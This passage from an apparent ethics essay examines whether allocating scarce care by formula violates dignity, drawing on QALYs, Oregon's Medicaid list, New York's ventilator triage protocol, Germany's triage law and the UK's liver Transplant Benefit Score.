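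Alan Williams, the economist whom Harris treats as the architect of QALYs, published a short reply alongside the paper. Williams also appeals to a kind of equality, in which a given improvement in health has the same value "no matter who gets it". He thinks a health service should provide that improvement unless doing so prevents a greater one for someone else. Williams says Harris would give everyone an equal right to be kept alive, however poor their prognosis and whatever the sacrifice for others. This slightly overstates Harris's view, because Harris allows that a few more hours or days may not be worth having, though he leaves that judgement to the patient.

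Williams's underlying point is still a good one. On Harris's view, it would be better to keep two 90-year-olds alive for another month than to give a teenager several more decades. *Are QALYs Discriminatory?* (2009) argues that it is strange to insist that lives have equal value without asking how much each person stands to gain. Considering the teenager's larger gain need not imply that older people matter less.

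Another defence, *Double jeopardy, the equal value of lives and the veil of ignorance*, uses the philosopher John Rawls's "veil of ignorance", a thought experiment in which people choose a policy without knowing which of the affected people they will turn out to be. A self-interested choice should therefore be fair to all. The defenders of QALYs argue that people behind the veil would want resources to go where they improve health most.

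Self-interested reasoning of this kind looks less decisive in Harris's example. Someone with an equal chance of being any of the seven patients can expect an average of one extra year if George gets the operation, and about 0.7 of a year if five of the others get theirs. But their chance of surviving is one in seven under the first policy and five in seven under the second. Many people would choose the second. The veil of ignorance supports rationing by QALYs only if people care about their expected number of healthy years and don't also care about escaping immediate death.

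Most people seem to feel a duty to save an identified person at almost any cost, which bioethicists call the *rule of rescue*. QALY calculations don't account for this duty. Harris cites a BBC programme's estimate of what a health authority could buy for £200,000: 10 QALYs from kidney dialysis, 266 from hip replacements or 1,197 from campaigns against smoking. A health authority that simply followed these figures would fund the campaigns instead of dialysis, and its dialysis patients would soon die. Harris thinks the authority should first look for more money elsewhere in the national budget, including in defence.

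It is hard to know how much weight to give the rule of rescue. The deaths of the smokers a campaign would save are as bad as those of the dialysis patients, even though nobody can predict which smokers would die. If all lives have equal worth, it seems odd to favour people because we can identify them. But anyone who thinks an identified person in danger has a special claim can consistently accept a formula for anonymous risks and reject one for an identified patient.

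Other early critics distrusted any use of a formula. Smith (1987), in *Qualms about QALYs*, argues that allocating money is essentially a political process, and that a "quantitative algorithm" obscures the value judgements involved without avoiding them. Grimley Evans, in *Medicine in Society*, similarly argues that politicians like to turn difficult political questions into technical ones. This criticism clearly applies to machine decisions, but it is more a demand for openness than an objection to calculation. It is weaker against a published threshold that ministers have visibly changed than against a calculation nobody can inspect.

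### Oregon's ranked list

England used QALYs despite all this. In the United States, objections much like Harris's changed the law, beginning when Oregon tried to reform Medicaid, the public health insurance programme for people on low incomes.

Oregon wanted to cover everyone below the federal poverty line. To afford this, it planned to rank pairs of conditions and treatments and pay only for those above the point where its budget ran out. The plan needed federal permission because it departed from Medicaid's normal rules, and in August 1992 the Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) refused it.

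HHS (1992) found considerable evidence that Oregon's list was based in substantial part on the premise that a disabled person's life is worth less than other people's. That premise was incompatible with the Americans with Disabilities Act, which had taken effect the month before. In a telephone survey, Oregon had asked residents to rate the quality of life in various states of health. According to HHS, the results quantified "stereotypic assumptions about persons with disabilities", since people without a disability tend to underestimate the quality of life of those who have one. Oregon's commission had noticed the same pattern in the survey.

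The state replied that the survey had little effect on the list. But HHS used Oregon's own statistical analysis to show that replacing every survey score with 0.5 would move more than 120 services at least 30 places, and one of them 161. Since the cut-off depended on each year's budget, a move of that size could decide whether patients got treatment.

HHS objected to the commissioners' judgement as well as to the arithmetic. The commissioners had adjusted the list by hand, using values such as "quality of life" and "ability to function", and HHS told them to redo the rankings without those factors. HHS also objected that Oregon would pay for liver transplants for most patients with cirrhosis but not for those whose cirrhosis came from alcohol, apparently without medical grounds for the difference.

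Only one objection touched on individual judgement. Oregon had placed life support for extremely small babies born before 23 weeks below the funding line. HHS pointed out that a 1984 federal law gave substantial deference to the treating doctor in such cases, so the state could not rule out life support for the whole category.

The government refused the plan on the legal ground of equal treatment, but Louis Sullivan, the health secretary, also had a practical motive. He wrote in a letter to the *New York Times* that Oregon would certainly have been sued if the government had approved the plan (letter included in Terdal, 2024, *Support for SB1508, banning Quality Adjusted Life Years in the Prioritized List*).

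HHS did not object to rationing itself. It told Oregon it could consider the cost of procedures and any neutral factor that did not take disability into account, and it invited a revised application. The next administration approved one in March 1993. *Oregon Wins OK to Ration Medical Care*, in the Los Angeles Times, reports that the new plan covered the first 568 items on the list but not the remaining 120, and added 120,000 people to the 240,000 already eligible. Oregon kept the ranking and the cut-off, the features that most resemble an automated decision.

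### Limits in federal law

Congress went further in the Affordable Care Act of 2010, which reorganised American health insurance. The relevant section, reproduced in the Social Security Administration's *Limitations on Certain Uses of Comparative Clinical Effectiveness Research*, bars Medicare, the federal insurance programme mainly for people over 65, from using a dollars-per-QALY threshold to decide what to cover. A research institute created by the Act may not use such a threshold either. The ban extends to any similar measure "that discounts the value of a life because of an individual's disability".

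This is the closest American law has come to rejecting the formula itself, but the wording shows that Congress was worried about how QALYs treat disabled people. Another clause bars the government from using the institute's research in a way that values extending the life of an elderly, disabled or terminally ill person less than extending someone else's. The government may still compare how well treatments extend life, even when they work less well because of a patient's age or disability. The Act also shows concern for individual choice by protecting patients who want to make their own trade-off between a longer life and the risk of disability, but that choice belongs to the patient rather than an official.

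The 2010 limit did not cover Medicaid. Thirty years after the refusal, Oregon's programme said it was still using QALYs, according to the National Council on Disability's *NCD Letter to Center for Medicaid and CHIP Services* (2022). The council also found that federal officials were not checking state plans for QALYs. In 2024 a committee of Oregon's House of Representatives voted for a bill to ban QALYs from the ranking.

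That year HHS issued a rule with a wider reach. *Value assessment methods* (2024), in the Code of Federal Regulations, bars organisations that receive HHS money from using "any measure, assessment, or tool" that discounts life extension on the basis of disability to deny people care or give them unequal access to it. The prohibition is narrow. If patients taking the example drug score 0.5 because of a disability, an American Medicaid programme may not count their four extra years as two when it decides whether to treat them. It may still count the years as four, compare the resulting cost of £15,000 per year of life with a limit, and refuse treatment. The rule applies equally to a committee's judgement, a spreadsheet and a learned model.

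The value-assessment provision appears to have survived a lawsuit against the 2024 rule. Seventeen states originally sued, but by 2026 the case had narrowed to a requirement that disabled people receive services in the community where possible (AJMC, 2026). A federal court in Texas struck out that requirement on 23 September 2026, at the joint request of the remaining states and the Justice Department. *Integration Mandate Provisions Vacated from HHS' Section 504 Regulation* (LeadingAge, 2026) does not list the value-assessment provision. The underlying disability statutes and the 2010 limit also remain in force.

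### The formula, its content or the missing judgement

The 1992 refusal and the two later federal limits all rest on equal treatment, and none invokes dignity. That distinction may matter less than it seems, because on many accounts having dignity means having the same worth as everyone else, and scoring a year of a disabled person's life as half a year seems to deny that equal worth. Defenders of the object version can reasonably cite these laws as evidence that some ways of quantifying lives are unacceptable even when they would produce more health overall.

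The laws give much less support to a general objection to machine decisions. In each case the remedy was to remove disability from the calculation, and HHS criticized the commissioners' adjustments as much as the survey scores. NICE is not a good precedent for handing decisions to machines either, because its committees are made up of people who can depart from the number. But it does show that a country can examine a policy of deciding by category for decades, hear the objections and keep the policy. That counts against the individual-consideration version of the dignity objection but not against the human-decider version.

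Oregon is now giving up its cut-off because federal officials require it to comply with Medicaid's ordinary rules on the benefits a state provides by 1 January 2027, a reason that has little to do with disability law. *Notice of Intent* (Wilson, 2026) describes a list of 641 lines, of which the state funds the first 470. Some treatments below the cut-off are medically necessary by Oregon's own definition, but the state denies them, with certain exceptions, because it has not funded them. In January 2026 federal officials confirmed that the state could no longer "make coverage and denial decisions based on the ranked position" of a treatment (quoted in Oregon Health Authority, 2026).

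From then on, Oregon will have to ask whether a treatment is medically necessary, and patients can appeal if the state refuses it. This comes closer than the 1992 decision to replacing a ranking with judgement about the particular case. But the state will keep the list as a guide to medical necessity, and Wilson expects the list to support many of the decisions. Oregon estimates that covering the additional services will raise its payments to the organisations that run the programme by only 0.7%.

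## Triage protocols for intensive care

When a hospital runs out of ventilators, its staff know whom their decision will harm, unlike legislators who set a speed limit. If two patients can't breathe unaided and only one ventilator is free, both are identified lives. A triage protocol uses medical facts about each patient to determine who gets the ventilator, so it is much closer than a speed limit to the decisions that Heyns does not want machines to make.

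The New York State Task Force on Life and the Law, whose members included doctors, lawyers, philosophers and clergy, published its *Ventilator Allocation Guidelines* in 2015 to prepare for an influenza pandemic. The guidelines revised a 2007 draft that other states had widely followed. The task force estimated that 18,619 New Yorkers would need a ventilator in the worst week of a pandemic as severe as that of 1918, when only 2,836 ventilators would be free. A bigger stockpile would not have solved the problem, because hospitals lacked the trained staff to run the extra machines. *Clinical and Ethical Considerations in Allocation of Ventilators in an Influenza Pandemic* (Han and Koch, 2020) reports that hospitals looked to the guidelines as a starting point in March 2020, when New York City became a centre of the Covid-19 pandemic. Han and Koch had both worked on the guidelines.

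The protocol is meant to save as many lives as possible. A life counts as saved if the patient survives the acute illness, however long or well they live afterwards. This avoids most of Harris's objections to QALYs, since someone who stands to gain seven years has no better claim than someone who stands to gain one. The task force also refused to rank patients by old age because it considered this discriminatory.

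### From a score to a colour

The protocol covers every acute patient who needs a ventilator, whether or not they have influenza. The patient's own doctor first checks for conditions that will kill the patient almost at once, even with treatment. These include some kinds of cardiac arrest, brain injuries that leave no response to pain, burns so severe that the predicted chance of survival is 10% or less, and any other condition that is equally hopeless.

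The 2007 draft excluded more people than the later version. The task force removed kidney dialysis from the list of exclusions because being on dialysis does not show that a patient is about to die. It removed some advanced cancers because doctors could disagree about which patients fitted the description. It also declined to exclude patients with a do-not-resuscitate order. A patient can refuse to be revived after a cardiac arrest without refusing a ventilator.

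The doctor then scores the remaining patients using the Sequential Organ Failure Assessment (SOFA), which gives 0 to 4 points for each of six systems: lungs, liver, brain, kidneys, blood clotting and blood pressure. A total of 0 means all six work normally, and 24 means all six have life-threatening problems. The total determines the patient's colour, which determines their priority. Doctors repeat the assessment after 48 and 120 hours on a ventilator, and every 48 hours after that.

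| Colour | First assessment | After 48 hours | After 120 hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red: highest priority | 7 or less, or only one organ failing | Score has fallen | 7 or less and clearly falling |
| Yellow: gets a ventilator if red patients don't need it | 8 to 11 | 7 or less, unchanged | 7 or less, down by fewer than 3 points |
| Blue: no ventilator during the shortage | Over 11, or an excluded condition | Over 11, or 8 to 11 and unchanged, or an excluded condition | Over 11, or 7 or less and unchanged, or an excluded condition |
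| Green: no ventilator needed | No significant organ failure | Coming off the ventilator | Coming off the ventilator |

Suppose four adults with scores of 5, 7, 9 and 13 need the only free ventilator. The patient with 13 is in the blue category and receives palliative care or another treatment, such as oxygen through a mask. The patient with 9 is yellow and has to wait until every red patient has a ventilator. The patients with 5 and 7 are both red, and the hospital draws lots between them because the task force does not think small differences in score show who is more likely to live.

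Suppose the patient with a score of 7 wins the draw. If the score is still 7 after 48 hours, this patient drops to yellow, and staff take the ventilator and give it to the red patient who lost. If the score has fallen to 6, the patient stays red and keeps the ventilator. The standard is tougher after 120 hours. A patient whose score has stayed at 4 since the previous assessment then drops to blue, the same category as someone with a score of 13, and can lose the ventilator to a newcomer with a score of 7.

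Hospitals also draw lots when several patients of the same colour could lose a ventilator. But if a group includes both adults and children, the child gets or keeps the ventilator. The task force considered treating patients in order of arrival, but thought this would disadvantage people who were poor, lacked transport or distrusted hospitals.

The task force forbids any comparison between patients of the same colour, saying that such comparison "evokes a war of all against all". It wants access to depend on each patient's own condition, but the protocol only partly achieves this. The cut-offs are fixed, so nobody's colour depends on who else is ill, but whether a yellow patient gets or keeps a ventilator depends on whether a red patient needs it. The ban on comparison does prevent finer ranking, in which a patient with a score of 6 would lose a ventilator to a new arrival with a score of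 5.

### An officer who never meets the patient

The treating doctor supplies the medical data, but a triage officer, or a committee in hospitals with enough staff, allocates the ventilators. Neither the officer nor the committee has direct contact with the patient. New York City's guidance on Covid-19 surges also provides for a triage officer or committee, and its protocol has the same steps.

The main reason for separating the roles is that doctors owe their loyalty to the patient in front of them. A doctor who also had to share out ventilators would be weighing that patient's survival against the survival of strangers, and patients could no longer trust their doctor to be on their side. The task force also wanted the same rules across the state, so that exhausted front-line staff would not have to improvise their own and no patient would lose a ventilator that a similar patient in a nearby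 hospital would keep.

This arrangement fits badly with the human-decider version of the dignity objection. Heyns values the chance that a human being who faces another will hold back. New York deliberately keeps the person who decides away from the patient, presumably because mercy towards that patient may lead to the death of someone waiting in the corridor. A human being still decides, but mostly by reading numbers off a chart. The task force rejected doctors' clinical judgement as the main method of allocation because it tends to be subjective. It recommended that appeals before a decision takes effect be allowed only on procedural grounds, for example if the officer had overlooked one of the criteria.

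The officer still has some discretion. The guidelines are voluntary and include an instruction to consider all relevant clinical factors. The chart for 120 hours also has no colour for a score between 8 and 11, so an officer with such a patient would have to use judgement.

Hospitals have had to make such choices outside a pandemic. During Superstorm Sandy in 2012, staff at Bellevue Hospital in New York City expected to lose power within two hours. A committee adapted an Ontario protocol, the model for New York's own, to choose which six intensive-care patients would get electricity from a backup generator.

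### Doubts about the score

People may object to triage scores on grounds of dignity, or only because the scores are wrong. The task force knew in 2015 that SOFA may not adequately predict an individual patient's outcome, because researchers had tested it on the records of intensive-care patients, including people with the H1N1 influenza of 2009. Sheri Fink, a critic of such protocols, discussed a pilot study in which some patients would have been taken off their ventilators after 120 hours under the protocol. Those patients had substantial survival rates if they stayed on them.

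The task force kept SOFA because it had nothing better. The score is easy to add up under pressure and leaves out judgements about quality of life. But it depends on laboratory tests, and in an emergency laboratories may not have enough staff to return results in time.

A patient who loses a ventilator because of a bad prediction can complain that the score was inaccurate, and a better score would answer that complaint. The patient may also complain that nobody considered their particular case, which is closer to the individual-consideration version of the dignity objection. A score describes how patients with similar organ function tend to fare, and a triage officer who reads only the chart does not ask whether this patient is an exception.

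Disability organisations challenged the guidelines during the first wave of Covid-19. On 7 April 2020, Disability Rights New York complained about them to the US Department of Health and Human Services, which had refused Oregon's ranked list in 1992. The New York Civil Liberties Union (2020) wrote to the department about the complaint nine days later.

People who always use a ventilator had particular reason to be afraid. The guidelines do not apply to them at home or in long-term care, but treat them like any other patient if they go into hospital. Because their lungs do not work without the machine, they may score the maximum 4 points for lungs before anyone considers the illness that brought them in. That leaves them only 3 more points before they drop out of the red group. Han and Koch acknowledge that the fear of losing a ventilator may keep these patients away from hospital. The task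 force thought it would be worse to apply the guidelines to everyone who depends on a ventilator, since that would mean disconnecting stable people, who would probably die as a result.

Advocates in New York responded with a statement of principles, posted on the website of the Center for HIV Law and Policy, that invokes disability law and calls for "consistent, objective criteria" rather than more discretion for doctors. They thought that bad criteria and a lack of criteria both endangered disabled patients.

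### Germany's duty to legislate

Germany had no law on triage when Covid-19 arrived. Doctors relied on recommendations from professional associations, chiefly DIVI, which represents intensive-care and emergency medicine. These recommendations prohibited giving anyone lower priority because of a disability, but counted frailty and other serious illnesses against a patient. Nine people, most of them severely disabled, complained to the Federal Constitutional Court that parliament had failed to protect them. They argued that this failure breached the constitution's ban on disability discrimination and might also violate their human dignity.

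In December 2021, the Federal Constitutional Court largely agreed with the complainants and told parliament to act as soon as possible (*Risks of disadvantages for persons with disabilities in triage situations*, 2021). It based this duty on the ban on disability discrimination and the danger to the complainants' lives. It said that exclusion amounting to an attack on human dignity could also create such a duty, but it did not base its decision on dignity.

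The evidence in the case gives reason to doubt that human judgement protects dignity. Medical experts told the court that intensive-care decisions may involve "subjective elements". Others said that professionals often misjudge the lives of disabled people and stereotype them without realising it. The court concluded that the law must require doctors to consider only a patient's short-term chance of surviving the acute illness. New York had defined survival the same way in 2015.

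The Federal Constitutional Court's press release *The legislator must take effective measures ensuring that persons with disabilities* (2021) explains how dignity limits a triage law. Respect for dignity "prohibits any weighing of life against life", but it does not in itself stop parliament from writing criteria for allocating scarce treatment. The court takes dignity seriously, having relied on it in 2006 to strike down a law that let the air force shoot down hijacked airliners. It seems to distinguish how much a life is worth from whether a treatment will work. Defenders of the object version could accept that distinction, though a patient who loses a bed to someone whose treatment is more likely to work might find it unconvincing.

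The court also let parliament choose rules of procedure, such as requiring several people to decide together, instead of criteria. In either case, it expected the treating doctors to keep final responsibility for the medical judgement.

Germany's parliament added section 5c to the Infection Protection Act in December 2022. According to the Library of Congress's *Germany*, when allocating scarce intensive care, doctors could consider only a patient's current, short-term probability of survival, and they had to ignore disability, age and frailty. Two doctors with at least two years' experience of intensive care had to examine the patients independently and agree on the decision. The section applied only to shortages caused at least partly by an infectious disease.

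The law also prohibited doctors from withdrawing treatment from one patient to give it to another. In New York, the patient whose score stayed at 7 would lose the ventilator after two days, but in Germany that patient would have kept it. The German rule probably leads to more deaths, since someone with an excellent chance of survival may die waiting for a ventilator that is doing another patient little good. A defender of the object version can say in the rule's favour that patients who still benefit from treatment should not have to keep qualifying for it.

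### Why the court voided the law

Fourteen doctors, together with the doctors' union, the Marburger Bund, challenged section 5c. The court voided the section in an order of 23 September 2025, published on 4 November. *Entscheidung des Bundesverfassungsgerichts* (2025), in the official gazette, the Bundesgesetzblatt, gives the ground as incompatibility with Article 12(1) of the constitution, which protects freedom of occupation.

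According to the Library of Congress, the court reasoned that this freedom includes a doctor's choice of how to treat patients, so a law on triage restricts it. Only a valid law can justify such a restriction, and the federal parliament had no power to pass this one. The constitution leaves to the states any power it does not give to the federation, and the court found no federal power that covered triage. In its view, section 5c dealt with the consequences of the pandemic rather than fighting the pandemic itself. Two of the eight judges dissented.

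The court based its decision on parliament's lack of power to legislate, not on dignity. It therefore did not consider whether the criteria or the ban on withdrawing treatment were acceptable in themselves.

The doctors had also argued that the law violated their freedom of conscience. This claim came closest to the human-decider version, because it treated triage as a decision that a particular person must be able to live with. The court accepted that treatment decisions can affect a doctor's conscience, but it rejected the claim because the doctors had described their work in general terms without identifying specific decisions.

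### Discretion or protection

Doctors' organisations celebrated the ruling as a victory for medical judgement. The Marburger Bund said it strengthened doctors' fundamental rights, and Bremen's regional medical chamber welcomed it under a headline about the importance of doctors' freedom to choose treatments (Ärztekammer Bremen's *Ärztliche Therapiefreiheit hat einen hohen Stellenwert*, 2025).

Edgar Pinkowski, the president of the medical chamber in Hesse, went further. In an editorial, the Hessisches Ärzteblatt's *Besser spät als nie* (2025), Pinkowski writes that a law can never regulate triage. On this view, setting priorities always takes a carefully weighed decision in the individual case, which combines medical assessment with ethics, humanity and responsibility. (The same editorial praises an official scale of doctors' fees for giving doctors and patients a fixed framework they can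 trust.)

Pinkowski's position combines the individual-consideration and human-decider versions of the objection, but its claim about law seems too strong. Doctors still have to weigh the case under a rule that age does not count or that two doctors must agree. Their own associations had published general recommendations on triage, so the associations evidently saw some use in guidance, but the complainants resisted guidance that was binding.

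Disability organisations wanted binding rules. The Deutscher Behindertenrat, an alliance of these organisations, called the ruling a fatal signal in its press release *Entscheidung des Bundesverfassungsgerichts zu Triage-Regelungen ist ein fatales Signal* (2025) and reported fears that protection would now depend on where people live. Germany's federal and state disability commissioners pointed out that the court had ruled only on formal grounds and urged the states to agree on uniform rules quickly (Beauftragte von Bund und Ländern für die Belange von Menschen mit Behinderungen, *Triage-Entscheidung des Bundesverfassungsgerichts*, 2025).

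The alliance set out its demands in April 2026 in the Deutscher Behindertenrat's *Positionspapier des Deutschen Behindertenrats zur Umsetzung der Triage-Beschlüsse des Bundesverfassungsgerichts (BVerfG)*. It argues that preventing discrimination is not a medical skill, so legislators should not leave it to doctors. It wants the law to rule out age, life expectancy, quality of life and general frailty as criteria, and to keep the ban on withdrawing treatment that still makes medical sense. It also wants written reasons for every decision, and representatives in hospitals to watch for stereotypes. Within these limits, the medical staff on site would still make the final decision.

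Yet the alliance, like Pinkowski, also asks for an individual decision in each case. The alliance means that doctors should judge the patient's actual chance of survival without relying on assumptions about people with the same disability, while Pinkowski means that no law should settle the priorities before the doctor sees the patient.

The alliance is stricter than New York about comparing patients. If several patients have a real chance of surviving with treatment, it wants nobody to compare their chances. It does not say how a hospital with a single ventilator should choose between them. Drawing lots would fit its position, but a patient with a 20% chance of survival would be as likely to get the ventilator as one with an 80% chance, and over many draws more people would die than if hospitals chose the patient more likely to survive.

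The states have been slow to fill the gap. In December 2025 a member of Berlin's parliament asked the city's government what it planned to do. The government replied that the power to legislate lies with the states, that all sixteen need the same rules, and that they are discussing whether and how to act together (Abgeordnetenhaus von Berlin, *Triage-Regelungen des Infektionsschutzgesetzes für verfassungswidrig erklärt*, 2025). It gave no timetable and did not describe what the rules would contain. When asked which guidelines would apply if hospitals had to triage patients now, it answered that Berlin was not in such a situation. Four months later, the Deutscher Behindertenrat was still calling on the states to act. The court's 2021 ruling still obliges legislators to protect disabled patients.

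### What it means to consider someone

Heyns objects to deciding about a death in advance and by category. New York's task force fixed its cut-offs in advance, but hospital staff apply them to the condition of each patient's organs and keep checking whether that patient is improving. Nothing else affects the decision, even if the patient is raising three children or a nurse has a hunch she will pull through.

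Triage protocols provide a good deal of individual consideration in the sense of careful attention to the patient's own condition, and a machine might provide more. They deliberately exclude individual consideration in the broader sense, where any fact about the patient could turn out to matter. Many disability advocates want this exclusion, because a doctor who can consider everything about a disabled patient can also question whether her life is worth saving.

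The demand for fixed criteria is a serious difficulty for the individual-consideration version of the objection. The people who want these criteria are among those most likely to die if the criteria are bad, and they still consider rules safer than a doctor's unrestricted judgement. But they have not asked for a machine to apply the rules. The German court and the Deutscher Behindertenrat both leave the final decision to medical staff, so their support for rules does not count against the human-decider version.

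Critics of the dignity objection could also overstate their case by calling these protocols settled practice. New York's task force consulted the public widely, including thirteen focus groups, but in 2015 it described its protocols as untested in real emergencies and advised against making them binding. Germany made its rules binding, but the court voided them retroactively less than three years later.

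## The British formula for allocating donor livers

When a liver comes from a British donor who has died of a brain injury, a computer usually ranks named patients from across the United Kingdom by how many extra days of life the liver would probably give each of them. The patient at the top gets the first offer, and nobody compares the candidates individually, whereas in New York a triage officer looks at the chart before allocating a ventilator. Of the accepted practices that critics of the dignity objection cite, the British formula is the closest to an automated life-and-death decision about identified people.

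On 1 April 2023, 815 people were on the UK waiting list for a liver. Another 1,148 joined over the following year, but only 884 had a transplant in that time (Mehew, Thomas and colleagues, 2026, *Acceptance of deceased donor livers in the United Kingdom*). Before 2018, a liver that no urgent patient needed went to a transplant centre, whose doctors chose the recipient. On 20 March 2018 NHS Blood and Transplant, the public body that runs organ allocation, introduced the Transplant Benefit Score to choose among most of the adults waiting for a liver from a brain-dead donor.

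### What the score measures

According to the British Liver Trust, a patient charity, the scheme could have ranked patients by need, utility or benefit. Ranking by need puts the sickest first, although they may not live long after the operation. Ranking by utility favours those who will live longest with the new liver, some of whom could safely have waited. The scheme instead ranks patients by benefit, meaning how much longer they are likely to live with the transplant than without it.

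Suppose a liver would suit two patients. Anna will probably live 1,600 days with it and 300 days without it, so her score is 1,300. Ben will probably live 1,700 days with it and 900 without, so his score is 800. Anna gets the offer, although Ben would live longer with the liver. The calculation covers only the next five years, or about 1,826 days, so nobody can score more than that.

The predictions come from the records of past patients. In *Transplant benefit-based offering of deceased donor livers in the United Kingdom*, Allen, Taylor and colleagues describe building one statistical model of survival on the waiting list and another of survival after a transplant. They then used a separate group of patients to simulate who would have received livers if the scheme had used either model's predictions alone or the difference between them. They found that the difference worked best, judged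 by deaths on the waiting list and years of life.

The score originally used 21 facts about the patient and 7 about the donor, according to NHS Blood and Transplant's *The new National Liver Offering Scheme* (2018). Doctors had previously used a score based on only four facts. The current policy, NHS Blood and Transplant's *Deceased Donor Liver Distribution and Allocation* (2025), lists 16 facts about the patient and 6 about the donor. The patient facts include age, type of disease, blood-test results and, for liver cancer, the size and number of tumours. Because the donor's age and health also count, a patient can rank first for one liver and much lower for the next.

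When an adult's liver becomes available, the scheme works in the following order.

1. Patients likely to die within days get the first offers, followed by a few other priority groups, such as children with a rare liver cancer and people who also need a heart or lungs.
2. If surgeons could split the liver, centres that treat children and very small adults can take part of it.
3. A program then picks one of two lists at random. Nine times out of ten it picks the main list, for people with chronic liver disease or the commonest liver cancer. Otherwise it picks a list of people with less common problems, such as severe itching, that usually have a lower priority.
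4. The program ranks compatible patients on the main list by their scores, and those on the other list by how long they have waited.

The program calculates scores to five decimal places, so a difference of less than a second in predicted life can decide who is offered a liver. It settles exact ties by registration number. New York's protocol would use a lottery to choose between patients that close together. The British predictions hardly justify such fine distinctions. The British Liver Trust calls them a "best guess" that "doesn't consider differences between people" in similar situations.

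### Who chose the weights

The score falls between a computed formula and a learned model, because committees of transplant specialists chose the goal but a statistical analysis of past patients set the weight of each fact. NHS Blood and Transplant's *National Liver Offering Scheme Ninety Month Review* records that statisticians updated these weights in October 2022. Whether a patient was already in hospital was a statistically significant predictor for people without cancer. After its advisers discussed this, NHS Blood and Transplant set the weight of that factor to zero in May 2023, so people could still overrule the analysis.

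Other effects were accidental. In September 2019, an update to the kidney and pancreas schemes introduced an "unexpected and untested change" to the liver scheme, which altered the number of patients named in the ranking. Removing the change took eight days.

A statistical model may also penalise behaviour that its designers never meant to consider. Drezga-Kleiminger, Wilkinson and colleagues (2025), in *Should We Use Behavioural Predictions in Organ Allocation?*, point out that hepatitis C is more common among people who inject drugs. Counting it in the score may therefore lower the priority of people who are likely to inject drugs in future, although nobody wrote such a rule. (Under the current policy, hepatitis C affects the scores of patients with liver cancer only.)

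Drezga-Kleiminger and colleagues don't think predicting behaviour is wrong in itself. They imagine two patients who are both twice as likely as average to reject a new liver, one because of her immune system and the other because he probably won't take his medication. They find no ethically relevant difference between the two predictions. In their survey of British adults, 92% accepted lower priority for the first kind of patient and 70% for the second.

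The object version of the dignity objection gives some support to the distinction some participants drew. Someone who might not take his tablets can still decide to take them, and lowering his priority by formula treats that decision as already made. Drezga-Kleiminger and colleagues acknowledge that he may die before he has the chance to choose. But a transplant team that predicted the same behaviour from an interview would also be treating his decision as already made, and under British guidelines teams are already supposed to select patients who are likely to comply with treatment.

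### Why older patients come first

The most disputed feature of the score is its treatment of age. In a 2024 study, researchers calculated scores for 1,808 people with chronic liver disease whom the Edinburgh transplant unit had assessed since 2002, using representative synthetic data for the remaining details. Patients aged 60 or over scored almost twice as high as those aged 25 to 49, although the two groups were equally sick on the standard British measure of liver disease, with a median of 56 in each.

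| Median prediction, in days | 60 or over | 25 to 49 |
|---|---|---|
| Survival with a transplant | 1,599 | 1,573 |
| Survival without a transplant | 263 | 861 |
| Difference between these medians | 1,336 | 712 |
| Median score in the study | 1,317 | 706 |

The last two rows differ slightly because the median of patients' scores need not equal the difference between two medians. Almost all of the older group's advantage arises because the model predicts that younger patients will survive longer on the waiting list without a transplant. This accounts for 598 of the 624 days separating the groups in the third row.

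The score counts at most five years (1,826 days) of survival after the operation, so it leaves out much of the advantage that younger patients would otherwise have. Suppose a 30-year-old would live another 30 years with a new liver and a 65-year-old another 12, and that their survival without it matches the medians in the table. The transplant would give the younger patient about 10,100 extra days of life and the older one about 4,100. Under the five-year limit, however, the younger patient gets a score of 965 and the older one 1,563, so the older patient ranks higher.

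Harris complained that QALYs disadvantage older people. The British score instead disadvantages younger people, though this may not be an error. Someone who thinks each life counts equally, however many years remain, might welcome a limit that excludes what happens after five years. But that view would not justify ranking the younger patient lower, and the designers had a practical reason for the limit, since they lacked longer-term data when the scheme began.

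Some older patients in the study had scores that would probably have got them a liver before they were ill enough to join the waiting list, whereas many younger patients had to become extremely ill first. The American and European schemes that the researchers examined did not favour older patients. If younger patients do survive longer while they wait, the British ranking at least helps those in more immediate danger. But the researchers warn that limited follow-up and biases in the waiting-list data may have made the predictions inaccurate. If so, some young people are waiting longer, or dying, because of a statistical error.

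### Fewer deaths at first

Allen and colleagues found that deaths on the waiting list fell significantly in the new scheme's first two years, while survival after a transplant was no worse. Doctors had previously chosen most of the recipients, so this is some evidence that a formula can do better than they did.

The later record is less clear. According to the ninety-month review of October 2025, the proportion of patients who died or became too ill for a transplant within a year of joining the list has varied between 6% and 12% since the scheme began, compared with 10% to 11% before. Survival one year after a transplant did not change significantly.

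These figures can't isolate the effect of the score because Covid-19 disrupted transplants. From 27 March to 9 July 2020, NHS Blood and Transplant suspended ranking by score and let centres choose any urgent patient. Mehew and colleagues found that donor livers were slightly more likely to go unused after March 2018, but so were livers outside the new scheme, so the score probably wasn't the cause.

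The score's treatment of patients with liver cancer caused another dispute. In *Should AI allocate livers for transplant?*, Drezga-Kleiminger, Demaree-Cotton and colleagues (2023) cite independent simulations suggesting that the score may be too simple to predict how much these patients would benefit. NHS Blood and Transplant later adjusted the calculation to deal with an unintended effect on them.

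A committee spent much of 2025 reviewing the whole scheme. In its draft report, it recommended a score that gives more weight to need and considers quality of life, which would change the scheme's goal as well as correct it. It also recommended that age not count as an unadjusted variable. It proposed standard extra points for certain diagnoses, a tool for calculating scores, and a way to appeal against a patient's priority. Manas (2025), in *Medical Director Bulletin*, announced in December that the committee had finished and that work on implementing its review would follow.

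All these proposals would still use a score to allocate livers. Some people found the formula inaccurate and others thought it had the wrong goal, but the committee responded by designing a better formula and letting people challenge its results.

### Where people still decide

Doctors decide who joins the waiting list. If a patient doesn't meet the national criteria, the transplant centre can appeal to a panel on which each of the other six centres has a vote. The panel approved 128 of the 149 appeals it received from 2011 to 2020. Of the adults who then had a transplant, 90% were alive five years later, so the doctors who appealed were mostly right. A successful appeal puts a patient on the list but does not raise their score.

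Surgeons can also decline a liver, and often do. They normally have 45 minutes to reply, and they weigh the organ's risks against those of waiting for another. In the ninety-month review, patients who received offers by name typically had two, and one had 34.

A surgeon cannot accept a liver meant for one patient and give it to another who seems more deserving. If the surgeon declines, the offer goes to the next patient in the ranking. Centres can choose the recipient only after the liver has gone through the earlier stages or met a trigger for what the scheme calls fast-track offers. Of the 2,006 livers that reached this stage because everyone had declined them, surgeons transplanted 777.

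The liver scheme comes close to the human control that Heyns would accept, since people set the goal, can change the weights and can refuse an individual organ. A stricter version of the human-decider view requires someone to deliberate about each person whose life is at stake. The scheme doesn't meet this requirement, because although a surgeon may think hard about whether to accept a liver for the top-ranked patient, nobody considers whether the second patient, who may die waiting, should have had it instead. Anyone who holds the stricter view must either object to the scheme or explain why allocating livers is different from other machine decisions.

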